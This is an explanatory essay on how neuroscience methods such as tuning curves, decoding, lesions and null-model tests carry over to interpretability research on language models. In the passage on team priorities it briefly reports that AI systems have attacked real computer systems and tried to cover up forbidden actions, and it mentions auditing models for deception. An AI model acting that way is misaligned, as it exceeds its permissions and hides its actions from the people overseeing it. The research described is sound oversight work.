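# Moving from neuroscience into interpretability research: which methods transfer and where they fail

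## What changes when the subject is an artificial network

Systems neuroscience studies how groups of neurons and brain areas produce perception and behaviour. Interpretability research explains the behaviour of artificial neural networks by examining their internal workings. These networks are computer programs made of many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, which a training procedure adjusts until the network performs a task well. Both fields study how many interacting parts produce behaviour, and some people trained in neuroscience have moved to interpretability and brought their methods with them.

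A unit in an artificial network multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The output is the unit's activation for that input. In symbols, a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is the constant and f is the function. Training sets the weights and the constant, which normally stay fixed afterwards, while the activations change with every input. A neuroscientist can think of a weight as the strength of a synapse and an activation as a firing rate, though a nerve cell fires in pulses over time and an activation is a single number. The tuning curve, a plot of how strongly one unit responds as a stimulus or variable changes, carries over directly.

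Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. Every layer reads from that vector and adds to it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. In a typical layer, attention first adds information from other positions, usually earlier ones. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a block of ordinary units, then processes the updated vector at each position separately and adds its output. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

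If a model reads "The keys to the cabinet" and gives "are" a higher probability than "is", a researcher may want to know where the model represents the subject as plural. One method is a linear probe, a simple linear model trained to read a chosen variable from a network's activations. Here it would compute a score, w·h + b, from the activations h and the learned parameters w and b, and classify the subject as plural whenever the score is above zero. Neuroscientists do the same with brain recordings and call it decoding. Another method is ablation, the counterpart of a brain lesion, which means removing or overwriting part of a network to see what changes. The researcher might set some units to zero, or to their average over many texts, and check whether the model still gives "are" the higher probability.

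### What the experimenter gains

Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, compared the working situations of interpretability researchers and neuroscientists in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). He had spent years looking inside artificial networks but admits to knowing little about actual neuroscience, so his account of laboratory work is an outsider's.

The most obvious gain is in recording. A physiologist can record only from the cells an electrode reaches, and only for a limited time. In an artificial network, a researcher can record every unit's response to millions of natural stimuli, without recording noise or synaptic fatigue, and can return later to find the same units unchanged. Much of a neuroscientist's skill lies in coping with scarce and noisy data, and that skill is much less useful here. For instance, averaging over repeated presentations of a stimulus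 achieves nothing when every presentation produces the same response.

An artificial network's wiring is available too. Neuroscientists have put great effort into mapping the connectome, the graph of which neurons connect to which, but Olah argues that even a finished map would leave out how strong each connection is and whether it excites or inhibits. In an artificial network, all of these numbers are stored in a file, though having them doesn't mean understanding them. Olah's later note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, likens a network's parameters to a compiled program, which a machine can run but a person can hardly read. People have to reverse engineer such a program even though they have all of it.

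Interventions also become exact. Optogenetics let neuroscientists test causes as well as correlations by using light to switch chosen neurons on or off. In an artificial network, a researcher can set any unit to any value or change a single connection. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* collects early examples. Bau and colleagues removed trees and windows from generated pictures by ablating units in the image generator. Hilton and colleagues made a game-playing agent unable to detect one particular enemy while leaving its other skills intact. Cammarata and colleagues rewrote a large piece of an image network by hand and inserted their version into the original.

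Finally, everyone can study the same subject. No two brains have the same neurons, and even the discoverer of an interesting cell soon loses access to it, because probes come out and animals die. Olah and colleagues, who worked on the photograph classifier InceptionV1, all knew that unit 4c:447 was a car detector, and anyone with a copy of the network could check. When neuroscientists repeat an experiment, they test whether a finding holds in another animal. Interpretability researchers can first confirm the finding in the identical network, but they still have to test whether it holds in a different one.

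Olah adds that studying artificial networks has a moral advantage because no animal suffers for it, though he notes that the networks themselves might someday deserve moral consideration.

### What depends on the kind of network, and on who holds the weights

Two of Olah's advantages belong mainly to image networks. One is weight-tying. A convolutional image network applies the same small detector at every place in the picture, so thousands of its units are copies of one another. Olah estimates that this cuts the number of distinct units in early vision by a factor of 10,000 or more. By the same estimate, the human primary visual cortex has about 150 million neurons, while the early layers of InceptionV1 have about 1,000 distinct units, few enough for people to study every one. A transformer also reuses its weights, at every token position, but it can still have millions of distinct units.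 GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, has 96 layers with 49,152 MLP units in each, or about 4.7 million in total, which is too many to inspect by hand.

The other is feature visualization, in which the researcher starts from random noise and adjusts the picture step by step until it activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. Olah values the method because it separates causes from correlations. A unit that responds to photographs of dogs might be detecting the whole head, only an ear, or something that often appears in the background. The optimised picture contains only what raised the activation, though Olah notes a caveat about the constraints that keep such pictures legible. The method depends on changing pixels by tiny amounts. Tokens can't be changed this way, because no word is slightly further along from "dog", and a search through token sequences easily ends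 in gibberish. The language counterpart was still a research problem at the end of 2025, when *NeurIPS 2025* (2025), a researcher's conference report, described ContextBench, a benchmark for methods that generate fluent text to activate a chosen feature.

Researchers also disagree about whether single units are worth recording. Many units looked polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several unrelated things. A famous one in an image network responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few units uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. On that view, complete recordings from every unit are of limited value until a second model has separated the concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that the field misread the evidence. Almost none of the units in InceptionV1's last layer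 had made sense. After making ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, Cammarata finds 99 to 100 per cent of them easy to interpret. In a companion article, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that MLP units in language models are sparse, predictable and possible to describe briefly. They used AI agents to generate the descriptions. Cammarata offers the general claim as a working hypothesis, and both pieces come from one company, Goodfire. If the claim holds, studying units one at a time, as physiologists study cells, will be more useful in language models than most of the field had supposed.

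All of these advantages require access to the weights. A company that sells a model over the internet usually returns only text and keeps the weights private. Outsiders then can't probe activations or ablate anything, and the company may withdraw that version of the model the next year. They can still present many stimuli and observe the behaviour, but this is less access than a physiologist has to a rat. The company's own staff keep all the advantages. Outsiders who want the full list have to work on models with published weights or train small networks themselves, and in either case they must argue separately that their findings apply to the closed model.

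Researchers can train the network they study, though, an advantage that Olah's list leaves out. Adam Shai, a neuroscientist who now studies transformers, told Mahalingam in *Understanding intelligence* (2025) that neuroscientists used to have to choose between human brains, which have rich cognition but allow very little access, and rats, which allow more access but have simpler behaviour. With an artificial network, they can choose the data, the complexity and the behaviour, and then look at everything.

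### Adam Shai's move

Shai took a PhD at Caltech and spent more than a decade in experimental and computational neuroscience, most recently at Stanford. He described his change of field in September 2024 on the AI safety podcast AXRP, in Filan's *36 - Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*. Near the end of his postdoc, he was studying how expectation and prediction affect processing in the visual cortex of rats. He trained the rats on simple tasks, which he described, slightly unfairly, as little more than choosing left or right. About a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he was talking to it while running these experiments, and its behaviour shocked him.

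Shai was shocked because he had assumed that intelligent behaviour must rest on features that neuroscientists find in brains, such as recurrence (connections that loop back so that activity at one moment feeds into the next) and the complicated structure of dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs. Then he read how a transformer works. Within one pass, information runs forward through the layers without looping back, and much of the arithmetic is close to linear. The architecture seemed to him "not interesting enough" to produce what he was seeing. He says that the system challenged his intuitions about intelligence more than almost any neuroscience paper he had read in some time, and that this was emotionally difficult. GPT-4 followed within months, and alongside his scientific interest he grew concerned about where such systems might lead.

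ChatGPT is a clear counterexample to the claim that fluent language requires cortical wiring, though it is no evidence that brains can do without that wiring. The intuition about recurrence was also less wrong than it first looked. Shai had long admired computational mechanics, a branch of physics concerned with predicting random processes, but had never found a use for it in the laboratory. When Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, an acquaintance from AI safety, suggested applying it to neural networks, Shai objected that transformers are not recurrent. The physicist Paul Riechers, who had a doctorate in the subject, independently raised the same objection. Riechers changed his mind when he realised that they could study dynamics across the context, because the model's representation of the text changes with each token it processes. So a question about dynamics that Shai had brought from neuroscience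 still applied to transformers, once he and Riechers looked for the dynamics across the text instead of in looped wiring.

Shai and Riechers began the work on the side with the researcher Sarah Marzen. Riechers was about to accept a tenure-track post in Spain. Shai spent six months as an affiliate of PIBBSS, an AI safety organisation that supports researchers from other sciences. Both men told Filan that PIBBSS had helped them start their research organisation, Simplex, which predicts what structure a network should contain before looking for it.

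While still doing experiments, Shai wrote in an Alignment Forum comment that neuroscientists lack a good grasp of what is important to look at in a brain. In 2025, he told Mahalingam that interpretability has much the same problem. In his view, the field has in many ways overtaken neuroscience, but its researchers still don't know exactly what they are looking for.

### Other researchers and the ways in

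Shai came from experimental neuroscience, while Jack Lindsey made a shorter move from theory. Lindsey earned his PhD at Columbia University's Center for Theoretical Neuroscience and now works on interpretability at Anthropic. In *AI psychology with Jack Lindsey*, he jokingly calls computational neuroscience "the fake neuroscience" because its practitioners never touch an animal. His team studies topics such as introspection and representations of emotion in language models. It also audits the company's production models by monitoring their internal activity for signs of deception. Outsiders can't do these audits because the models' weights are closed. David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist, followed an older pattern, spending almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs while holding an academic appointment at Stanford (*Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?*,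 2026).

In 2026 the most visible way in is MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors. MATS lists an interpretability stream under Riechers and Shai, and it lists Lindsey as a mentor in an Anthropic stream (*Jack Lindsey*). Mentors change between rounds, so applicants should check which streams are taking people. Seniority need not be an obstacle. Riechers joined in early 2024, well after finishing a doctorate, despite having heard that MATS might be too junior, and valued the machine learning knowledge of the people there. An affiliateship like the one Shai held at PIBBSS suits someone who already has a research programme. A laboratory may also hire a computational neuroscientist fairly directly, as Lindsey's case shows.

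### An appeal to neuroscientists, and their reply

In March 2026, Olah made the case to neuroscientists for moving into interpretability research, in a keynote given by video link to Cosyne, the annual conference on computational and systems neuroscience, in Lisbon. Olah asked the organisers not to post the recording, so the account below relies on one attendee's notes, published about a month later as *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026).

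According to this account, Olah said that people had two to three years to influence what AI does to the world, and he listed some personal worries, including that AI systems may deserve moral consideration. He repeatedly asked for help between the technical parts. The attendee reconstructs two reasons for these appeals. The first is that brains and language models both have neurons, so some of the same tools apply. The second is that language models are easier to study than brains, so if researchers cannot understand the models, they probably cannot understand the brain either.

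The attendee accepts both reasons but still thinks Olah misjudged the audience. Ten years ago, people could enter neuroscience without deciding whether they were interested in intelligence or in the brain. The attendee believes that those who care about intelligent systems have since mostly left for AI, where there is also more money, and that those who remain want to understand animals. The attendee says they are more interested in the intelligence of worms than in superhuman intelligence. A hostile question after the talk drew applause.

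One person's impression of a hall cannot establish what most of the 1,366 attendees wanted. The conference's description is compatible with both positions, because Cosyne invites researchers from artificial intelligence, but to explore "the neural basis of behavior and cognition". Two of the conference's founders, Tony Zador and Alex Pouget, already held different views on this two years earlier, at a Cosyne panel on neuroscience and AI recorded in Brain Inspired's *BI 187* (2024).

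The objection is about what people want to know, not whether their methods are useful. Someone who cares only about worms might still want to try a method on a network first, where it is easier to find out that the method fails. Olah's second reason supports only this use of networks. If a method fails on the easier system, that suggests it will also fail on the harder one, but a success may depend on access that researchers don't have to brains. The attendee keeps a tally of such trials, in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording's 2017 paper on whether a neuroscientist could understand a microprocessor is a "no" and the chatbot is, for now, a "maybe".

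## Testing a method on a system that is already understood

A method can turn recordings into an orderly picture and still give the wrong account of how a system works. This error is hard to catch in a brain because nobody has the right account to compare it with. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied standard neuroscience methods to a computer chip that engineers understand completely. They then compared the results with the ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of how the chip works.

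Jonas and Kording borrowed the idea from Yuri Lazebnik, who asked in 2002 whether a biologist could fix a radio. Lazebnik imagined biologists buying many identical radios, shooting them with metal particles at short range and recording which damaged component went with which fault. His test of understanding was whether someone could repair a broken radio. Jonas and Kording used a simulated chip because they wanted a system closer to a nervous system in complexity. They also wanted to challenge the belief that neuroscience mainly lacks data, and the simulation could give them all the data they wanted.

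### The chip and its three behaviours

The MOS 6502 and a close variant, the 6507, were the processors in early home machines such as the Apple I and the Atari Video Game System. A group called Visual6502 removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (electrically controlled switches) connect. A simulator using that wiring diagram can reproduce the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

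Jonas and Kording used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours, and simulated ten seconds of each. Nobody played the games, because the simulator was too slow and lacked the hardware for the controls, so the chip only started them up.

Engineers explain such a chip in levels. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the parts that carry it out. To add two numbers, it sends the contents of two registers, which store one byte each, to an arithmetic unit. That unit contains an adder made of one-bit adders. Each one-bit adder is built from logic gates, and each gate is built from a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether any method would lead a researcher towards this explanation.

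### What the standard methods found

Jonas and Kording first analyzed the chip's wiring. Their previously published clustering algorithm sorted the transistors around three registers into types according to their connections. One type stored digital state, two worked mostly as inverters (which turn a 1 into a 0 and the reverse), and another controlled the flow of data between the registers and a data bus. These types correspond to real roles in the circuit but not to different kinds of component, because the chip has only one physical kind of transistor. The wiring diagram was necessary and sufficient to simulate the chip, but neither the diagram nor the list of types explained how the chip computes.

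To build tuning curves, Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a spike, then plotted its recent spike rate against the brightness of the latest pixel. A few transistors were strongly tuned, but none of the five shown in the paper is directly involved in setting the pixel's brightness. Their switching probably varied with brightness because both changed as the game moved from one stage to the next. A physiologist who recorded such a curve in the visual cortex would be tempted to call the cell a brightness detector.

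Neuroscientists also record averages over many cells, using brain scans or local field potentials, which are electrical signals from a small patch of tissue. Transistor switching averaged over patches of the chip looked much like brain activity. Its power fell with frequency in roughly the pattern that researchers often read as a sign of self-organised criticality, in which a system keeps itself poised between order and disorder. Each region also had its own rhythms. In the chip these rhythms are by-products of repeated operations, and modelling the chip as a set of coupled oscillators would make little sense. As in the brain, most pairs among 64 transistors seemed almost independent, yet predictions of how many switched together were very poor when they assumed that all 64 were independent.

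Granger causality gave a mixture of right and wrong answers. The method compares two predictions of a signal Y. One uses only Y's own past:

Yₜ = a₁Yₜ₋₁ + … + aₚYₜ₋ₚ + error

The other adds the past of a second signal, X:

Yₜ = a₁Yₜ₋₁ + … + aₚYₜ₋ₚ + b₁Xₜ₋₁ + … + bₚXₜ₋ₚ + error

X "Granger-causes" Y if adding X's past to Y's own past gives a better prediction of Y. Jonas and Kording applied a version that also takes the other recorded regions into account. It correctly indicated that the decoders affect the status bits and that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that collects results. But it also showed communication between two parts of the decoder in Donkey Kong that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's obvious effect on the registers. Without the wiring diagram, a researcher couldn't tell the true connections from the false ones. In a public question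 session (Jonas and Kording, 2017, *PLOS Science Wednesday*), Kording said that statisticians know these "connections" are only statistical regularities, while every experimentalist he had discussed them with wanted to read them as causes.

Jonas and Kording applied the last method, dimensionality reduction, to all 3,510 transistors at once. It describes many signals as mixtures of a few. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the data matrix X by a product WH, where H holds a few time courses, W holds how strongly each transistor follows each one, and no entry may be negative. They used six components, chosen by hand because six gave the most interpretable results, and correlated each with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One component followed the chip's clock, another followed the clock in its opposite phase, and a third followed the signal that switches the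 chip between reading and writing memory.

These were real signals, and in a brain study such a match usually counts as evidence that the brain uses the variable. But the clock ticks whatever program is running, and the read–write signal doesn't show what the chip is reading or why. Unlike a brain researcher, Jonas and Kording also had a list of the right signals and could search 150 pairings of component and signal for the clearest matches, knowing that the matches meant something.

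### Why there is no Donkey Kong transistor

For the lesions, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time permanently on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Lesions to 1,565 transistors had no effect, and lesions to 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two games and 186 stopped only one. (The published counts add up to one more than the chip's total.)

Some of those 186 transistors were necessary for Donkey Kong but not for either of the other games. It would be wrong to conclude that they are Donkey Kong transistors, even though the intervention is exact and the effect specific, which lesion studies ordinarily treat as good evidence. A game is a list of instructions in memory, and the same chip carries out the instructions of every game.

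Suppose one transistor helps carry a 1 from one binary digit to the next during addition. If Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that needs this carry during start-up, forcing the transistor on will stop only Donkey Kong. A fourth game that needs the same carry during start-up would stop too. The transistor's function is carrying, and calling it a "Donkey Kong transistor" would only describe which of the three games needed it to start.

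The experiment supports the claim that only one of these three behaviours needs this part, but not that the part exists for that behaviour. The other counts are just as easy to misread, because a transistor whose lesion has no effect may matter once play begins, and one whose lesion stops every game could be part of any step in the cycle that fetches and executes instructions. Researchers can make the same mistakes when they ablate units in a language model and compare the damage on a handful of tasks.

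### Is a chip a fair test?

When Jonas presented the work at an MIT workshop, some of the audience said they'd had the same idea years earlier. Others said he was taking the analogy too far and attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Gaël Varoquaux, a machine-learning specialist, called the 6502 "about as different from a brain as it could be", according to a reader's comment on Slashdot.

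Jonas and Kording accept that brains, unlike the chip, are noisy, massively parallel and products of evolution, and that a typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor. But they argue that most of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand. It is small and deterministic, with one kind of component and far fewer modules than a brain. They see little reason to expect the same methods to give more meaningful results on a brain.

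This reply is strong for tuning curves and Granger causality, which can mislead in any system where signals share a cause, but it is weaker for lesions. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Tyler Benster points out that a damaged chip usually either crashes or keeps running, while brain damage more often changes behaviour by degrees. Vladimirov and colleagues used a laser to destroy small groups of neurons that were active during swimming in zebrafish larvae. Some lesions weakened swimming as expected, but one, in an area thought important for swimming, made the fish swim more often. Graded effects like these are more informative than a game failing to start, so Benster suspects that mapping modules teaches us more about brains than about computers. He still agrees that lesioning a whole chip this way would not reveal how it works.

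Benster also describes an experiment that Jonas and Kording left out. A researcher could set the inputs of one transistor and watch its output, then do the same with a few transistors to discover the logic gates, then with an adder. Together with the wiring diagram, this would probably produce the engineer's hierarchy, but the researcher has to know which transistors belong together before stimulating them as a module. Jonas and Kording similarly think that someone who already understands binary numbers could find an adder. Benster concedes that nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether it has this kind of hierarchy.

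Another complaint is that the methods were crude and the analysts naive. Jonas and Kording describe their work as a check on naive use, and they allow that newer statistical tools might do better. They defend their choice of tools on the grounds that neuroscientists learn them as graduate students and keep using them. They also concede that simulating only start-up left much of the chip's computation out of the data, which limits what dimensionality reduction could find.

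The lack of a task that isolates one function is the most damaging of these weaknesses. If the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, the lesions might have picked out the parts that perform it. Jonas and Kording agree, but reply that neuroscientists can hardly ever make an animal use only one aspect of its brain. This is a good defence of the comparison with brains, but it doesn't apply to interpretability researchers, who choose every input to a network and can design sets of texts that differ in one respect. If they copy the three-games design, they accept a limitation they could avoid.

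### What would count as understanding

Jonas and Kording judged that the results fell well short of a satisfying understanding, though they did not score the methods. They took a satisfying understanding to be the engineer's account of a system in levels. They also mention the levels that David Marr and Tomaso Poggio distinguished: the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses and the physical parts that carry it out. A reader can accept every result in the paper and still dispute whether this is the right standard.

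It may not be possible to understand a trained network through a short hierarchical description. People designed the 6502 microprocessor in modules, so such a description was bound to exist. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) doubted that one exists for a network trained on a complex task. They wrote that no one could explain from the weights how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

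Lillicrap and Kording put this in terms of compressibility. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough never to lose. Go has around 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonably probable games, and nobody has found a compact way to evaluate a position. Everyday knowledge is even harder to compress. No general principle would let anyone derive that balloons are made of rubber or foil, or that clowns often hold them, so a system that performs as well as a person has to store such facts.

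Some neuroscientists hope to summarize the brain the way physicists summarize a gas, using quantities like temperature and pressure without tracking each atom. Lillicrap and Kording respond that the atoms in a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, while each neuron may be unique and carry effects that go back to birth. They recommend studying the architecture, the objective and the learning rule instead, because these are short enough to write on a page.

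Their argument depends on the demanding requirement that a description be both compact and able to do the task. An account of how a language model makes its verbs agree can leave out what the model knows about balloons. Evidence since 2019 also bears on their pessimism. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of units have one main job and that only 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. That is far more than anyone could read from a network in 2019. But Jonas and Kording knew exactly what every transistor on the chip did, and they wanted to explain how the transistors combine. Labels for a model's units also leave open how the units combine, which is why Cammarata studies circuits as well.

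Some of the largest teams have stopped making complete explanation their main goal. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, the team has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

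Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but most of the reasons he gives for the shift away from seeking one concern urgency. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone has to find out why. Newer models also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text will miss more. The shift is therefore weak evidence that full explanation is impossible, but it changes what a method has to achieve. The component that followed the chip's read–write signal explains nothing about Donkey Kong, but it would make a decent alarm for unexpected writes to memory. An engineer could test that alarm by knowing only when the chip was writing, without knowing how the chip works. Even this limited ground truth can be hard to get for an alarm that detects deception, because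 someone has to establish which answers were deceptive.

### Using artificial networks as the test

A trained network is a closer stand-in for a brain than a chip is. Before the chip study, *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) proposed that neuroscientists consider what it would mean to understand an artificial network when they already know everything about it, including its whole training history.

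Grace Lindsay, now at New York University, turned this into a research programme. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022), she argues that a network can serve as a test if it satisfies the method's assumptions, even if it doesn't work like a brain. Artificial networks easily meet the assumptions of tuning curves, decoders and dimensionality reduction. Most can't test methods for studying rhythms or trial-to-trial noise, because they have neither. Lindsay developed the proposal with David Bau in *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding* (2023), which argues that such tests would mainly teach researchers about the tools themselves. The Transmitter reports that she has since suggested merging the fields that study brains and AI systems under the name "neural systems understanding".

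Researchers can inspect every part of a trained network but usually don't know its algorithm, so they can't check a method's results against a known answer, as they can with the 6502. Lindsay regards this as an advantage, because people who know the answer may steer an analysis towards it without noticing. Jonas and Kording could have done this when they chose six components by hand. Tests on simple, hand-made data also favour methods that find simple, expected mechanisms.

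Lindsay proposes "experimentally-validated understanding" as an alternative to checking a method's results against known answers. The researcher applies a method, derives a hypothesis from the result and runs an experiment that could refute it. Lindsay grades the outcomes from lowest to highest: results that can't be interpreted, results that offer some intuition but are too vague to act on, results clear enough to guide a new experiment, and results that the new experiment confirms.

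Lindsay's example is a network that classifies handwritten digits despite several types of image noise. Demixed principal component analysis tries to split the network's activity into components that vary with the digit and components that vary with the noise. The result is inconclusive if the components stay mixed, but if they separate, the researcher can hypothesize that the network keeps the two kinds of information apart. To test this, the researcher rebuilds the activity without the noise components and measures accuracy, which should rise if the hypothesis is right. She wants researchers to choose the methods and networks in advance and publish every outcome, because otherwise only the successes will appear.

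Requiring a confirmed prediction sets a higher bar than most of the chip analyses had to clear, but a confirmed prediction is weaker than ground truth. The Donkey Kong hypothesis would pass an easy version of the test, because it correctly predicts that forcing the same transistor on again will stop Donkey Kong and spare the other two games. Only an experiment that separates the hypothesis from its rivals, such as running a fourth game that uses the same addition, would show the mistake, and the researcher has to think of the rival first. *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) raises a related doubt about how much an artificial network that matches recorded neurons well reveals about the brain's own computation.

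Researchers who want to check a method against known answers on a trained network can get some of those answers by training the network on data from a process they already know. They then know what the network had to learn, but still not how it does it.

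## Adapting decoding and lesion experiments, and checking the results

Researchers seldom know the process behind a network's training data that well, so they have to build checks into their experiments. Neuroscientists have already made many of the mistakes that these checks should catch. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares how the two fields infer mechanisms from observations and proposes five principles for doing so. Its advice applies to choosing which parts of a network to measure, judging what a decoder can establish and interpreting a lesion.

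### Single units or populations

Physiologists have traditionally looked for cells with clear tuning curves. But many cells in the prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and flexible behaviour, respond to mixtures of task variables. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) showed that they could still decode task variables from the population after excluding the cells individually selective for them.

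A small example shows why mixing can be useful. Suppose an animal must respond when it sees exactly one of two cues. Let x₁ and x₂ each equal 1 when their cue is present and 0 when it is absent. A downstream cell that fires when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold can't solve this task from x₁ and x₂ alone. It can if it also receives input from a cell that fires only when both cues are present, whose output is x₁x₂, because the weighted sum x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ equals 1 when exactly one cue is present and 0 otherwise. But a plot of that extra cell's response to the first cue would change depending on whether the second was present.

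Neuroscientists still disagree about how common such cells are. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* reports only limited mixing of this kind in both areas, though more in the prefrontal cortex.

The counterpart in networks is the polysemantic unit, and He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, list the two together as a problem that the fields share. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether clearly tuned units matter more than confusing ones. They borrowed a selectivity index from systems neuroscience:

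selectivity = (μₘₐₓ − μᵣₑₛₜ) / (μₘₐₓ + μᵣₑₛₜ)

Here μₘₐₓ is a unit's average activation for the image class that activates it most, and μᵣₑₛₜ is its average over all other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

They then ablated units one at a time and measured the damage. In a network that classified handwritten digits, selectivity hardly predicted the damage (a correlation of 0.095). In networks that classified small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so ablating more selective units tended to do less damage, mostly because of the early layers. In a larger photograph classifier, ablating highly selective units did no more damage than ablating unselective ones.

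These results are averages over units, and they measure damage to overall performance, which can hide a large loss on one class. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found units whose removal hurt accuracy on specific classes. As a control, it also tested random directions, each a mixture of many units. Individual units were more specialised towards particular classes than these mixtures, although the difference in overall accuracy was small. Hu and colleagues also cite 2020 work by Bau and colleagues that changed a network's behaviour by manipulating units with an obvious meaning. Morcos and colleagues point out that they measured selectivity for whole classes and not for simpler features.

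Redundancy makes the comparison harder still, because if several units carry the same information, removing one may have no effect. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes a study that confirmed the result for single units but found selectivity somewhat beneficial when it removed many units together.

Hu and colleagues therefore advise researchers to treat the choice of unit, circuit or population as a hypothesis. Researchers who find a selective unit can check whether the rest of the population still carries the information, and those who find a pattern across a population can check whether a few units are enough to produce the behaviour. Cammarata's evidence that most units have a describable function makes single units a more promising place to start, but a unit that is easy to describe can still have little effect on the output.

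### Decoding and the dead salmon

A linear probe and a decoder for brain recordings have the same weakness: the experimenter trains them, so they can pick up information that the system itself ignores. Suppose a probe reads a variable from the activations h using weights w, while a unit in the next layer reads h using weights v. If v and w are at right angles, then v·w = 0, and

v·(h + cw) = v·h

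for any number c. Moving the activations along w changes the probe's answer but has no effect on this unit's input. If every later unit reads the activations in this way, the variable is perfectly readable along w and plays no part in the output.

Hu and colleagues give examples from both neuroscience and interpretability. Grootswagers and colleagues could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system in people looking at pictures, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object. Ravichander and colleagues found that language models encode linguistic properties that their training task doesn't require. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour depends on the information the probe decodes.

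A decoder can also return a result where there is nothing of interest. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Analysis methods common at the time tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, and identified some whose signals seemed to predict what the photographs showed. If a researcher tests 10,000 places containing only noise and accepts any result with a p-value below 0.05, about 500 will pass.

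The counterpart in a network is to analyze a model with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does this with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. It replaces BERT's weights with random numbers, then runs the model on 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the model's activation patterns correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance.

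Correcting for the number of tests removes the stray correlations, but a probe on a network with random layers can still beat guessing. Those layers still produce different activations for "wonderful" and "awful", and the probe learns from its labels which is which. Beating guessing is therefore not enough, and the probe on the trained network also has to beat probes on a null model, a comparison system that lacks the mechanism sought.

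To run the test, the researcher makes B copies of the network with random weights, trains the same kind of probe on each and records its accuracy. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of null results at least as large as the observed one) / (B + 1)

If four of 100 random copies match or beat the trained network, p = 5/101, or just under 0.05. If none does, p = 1/101, or about 0.01. With only 20 copies, p can be as low as 1/21, or about 0.048, so the test need not take much compute.

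*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied this test to sentiment probes, using 1,000 sentences and 100 randomised copies of BERT. Probes on the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random networks at any layer. The trained model's advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, so a larger test might separate them.

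For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers may still carry this information, because much of it is already in the embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each token before its first layer, and it survives a pass through random layers. When a layer doesn't beat the null, the test has found no sign that the trained layers add to what a probe could already read. The increase over the null is more useful than the increase over guessing, which also includes what a probe can read from the random copies.

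This increase is easier to see in the geography experiment. The probe had to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. The null model kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The random layers lowered this to about 0.38, while the trained layers raised it slightly, so the trained model was clearly above the null in the final layers.

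The model had therefore learned some geography, but most of what the probe could decode was already in the embeddings before the first layer. Training had produced those embeddings too, so a null that randomised them as well would have tested whether the model had learned any geography at all, rather than whether its layers added some. Researchers need to say which null they used, particularly when they claim that a network has built a model of something, as Simplex does about belief states.

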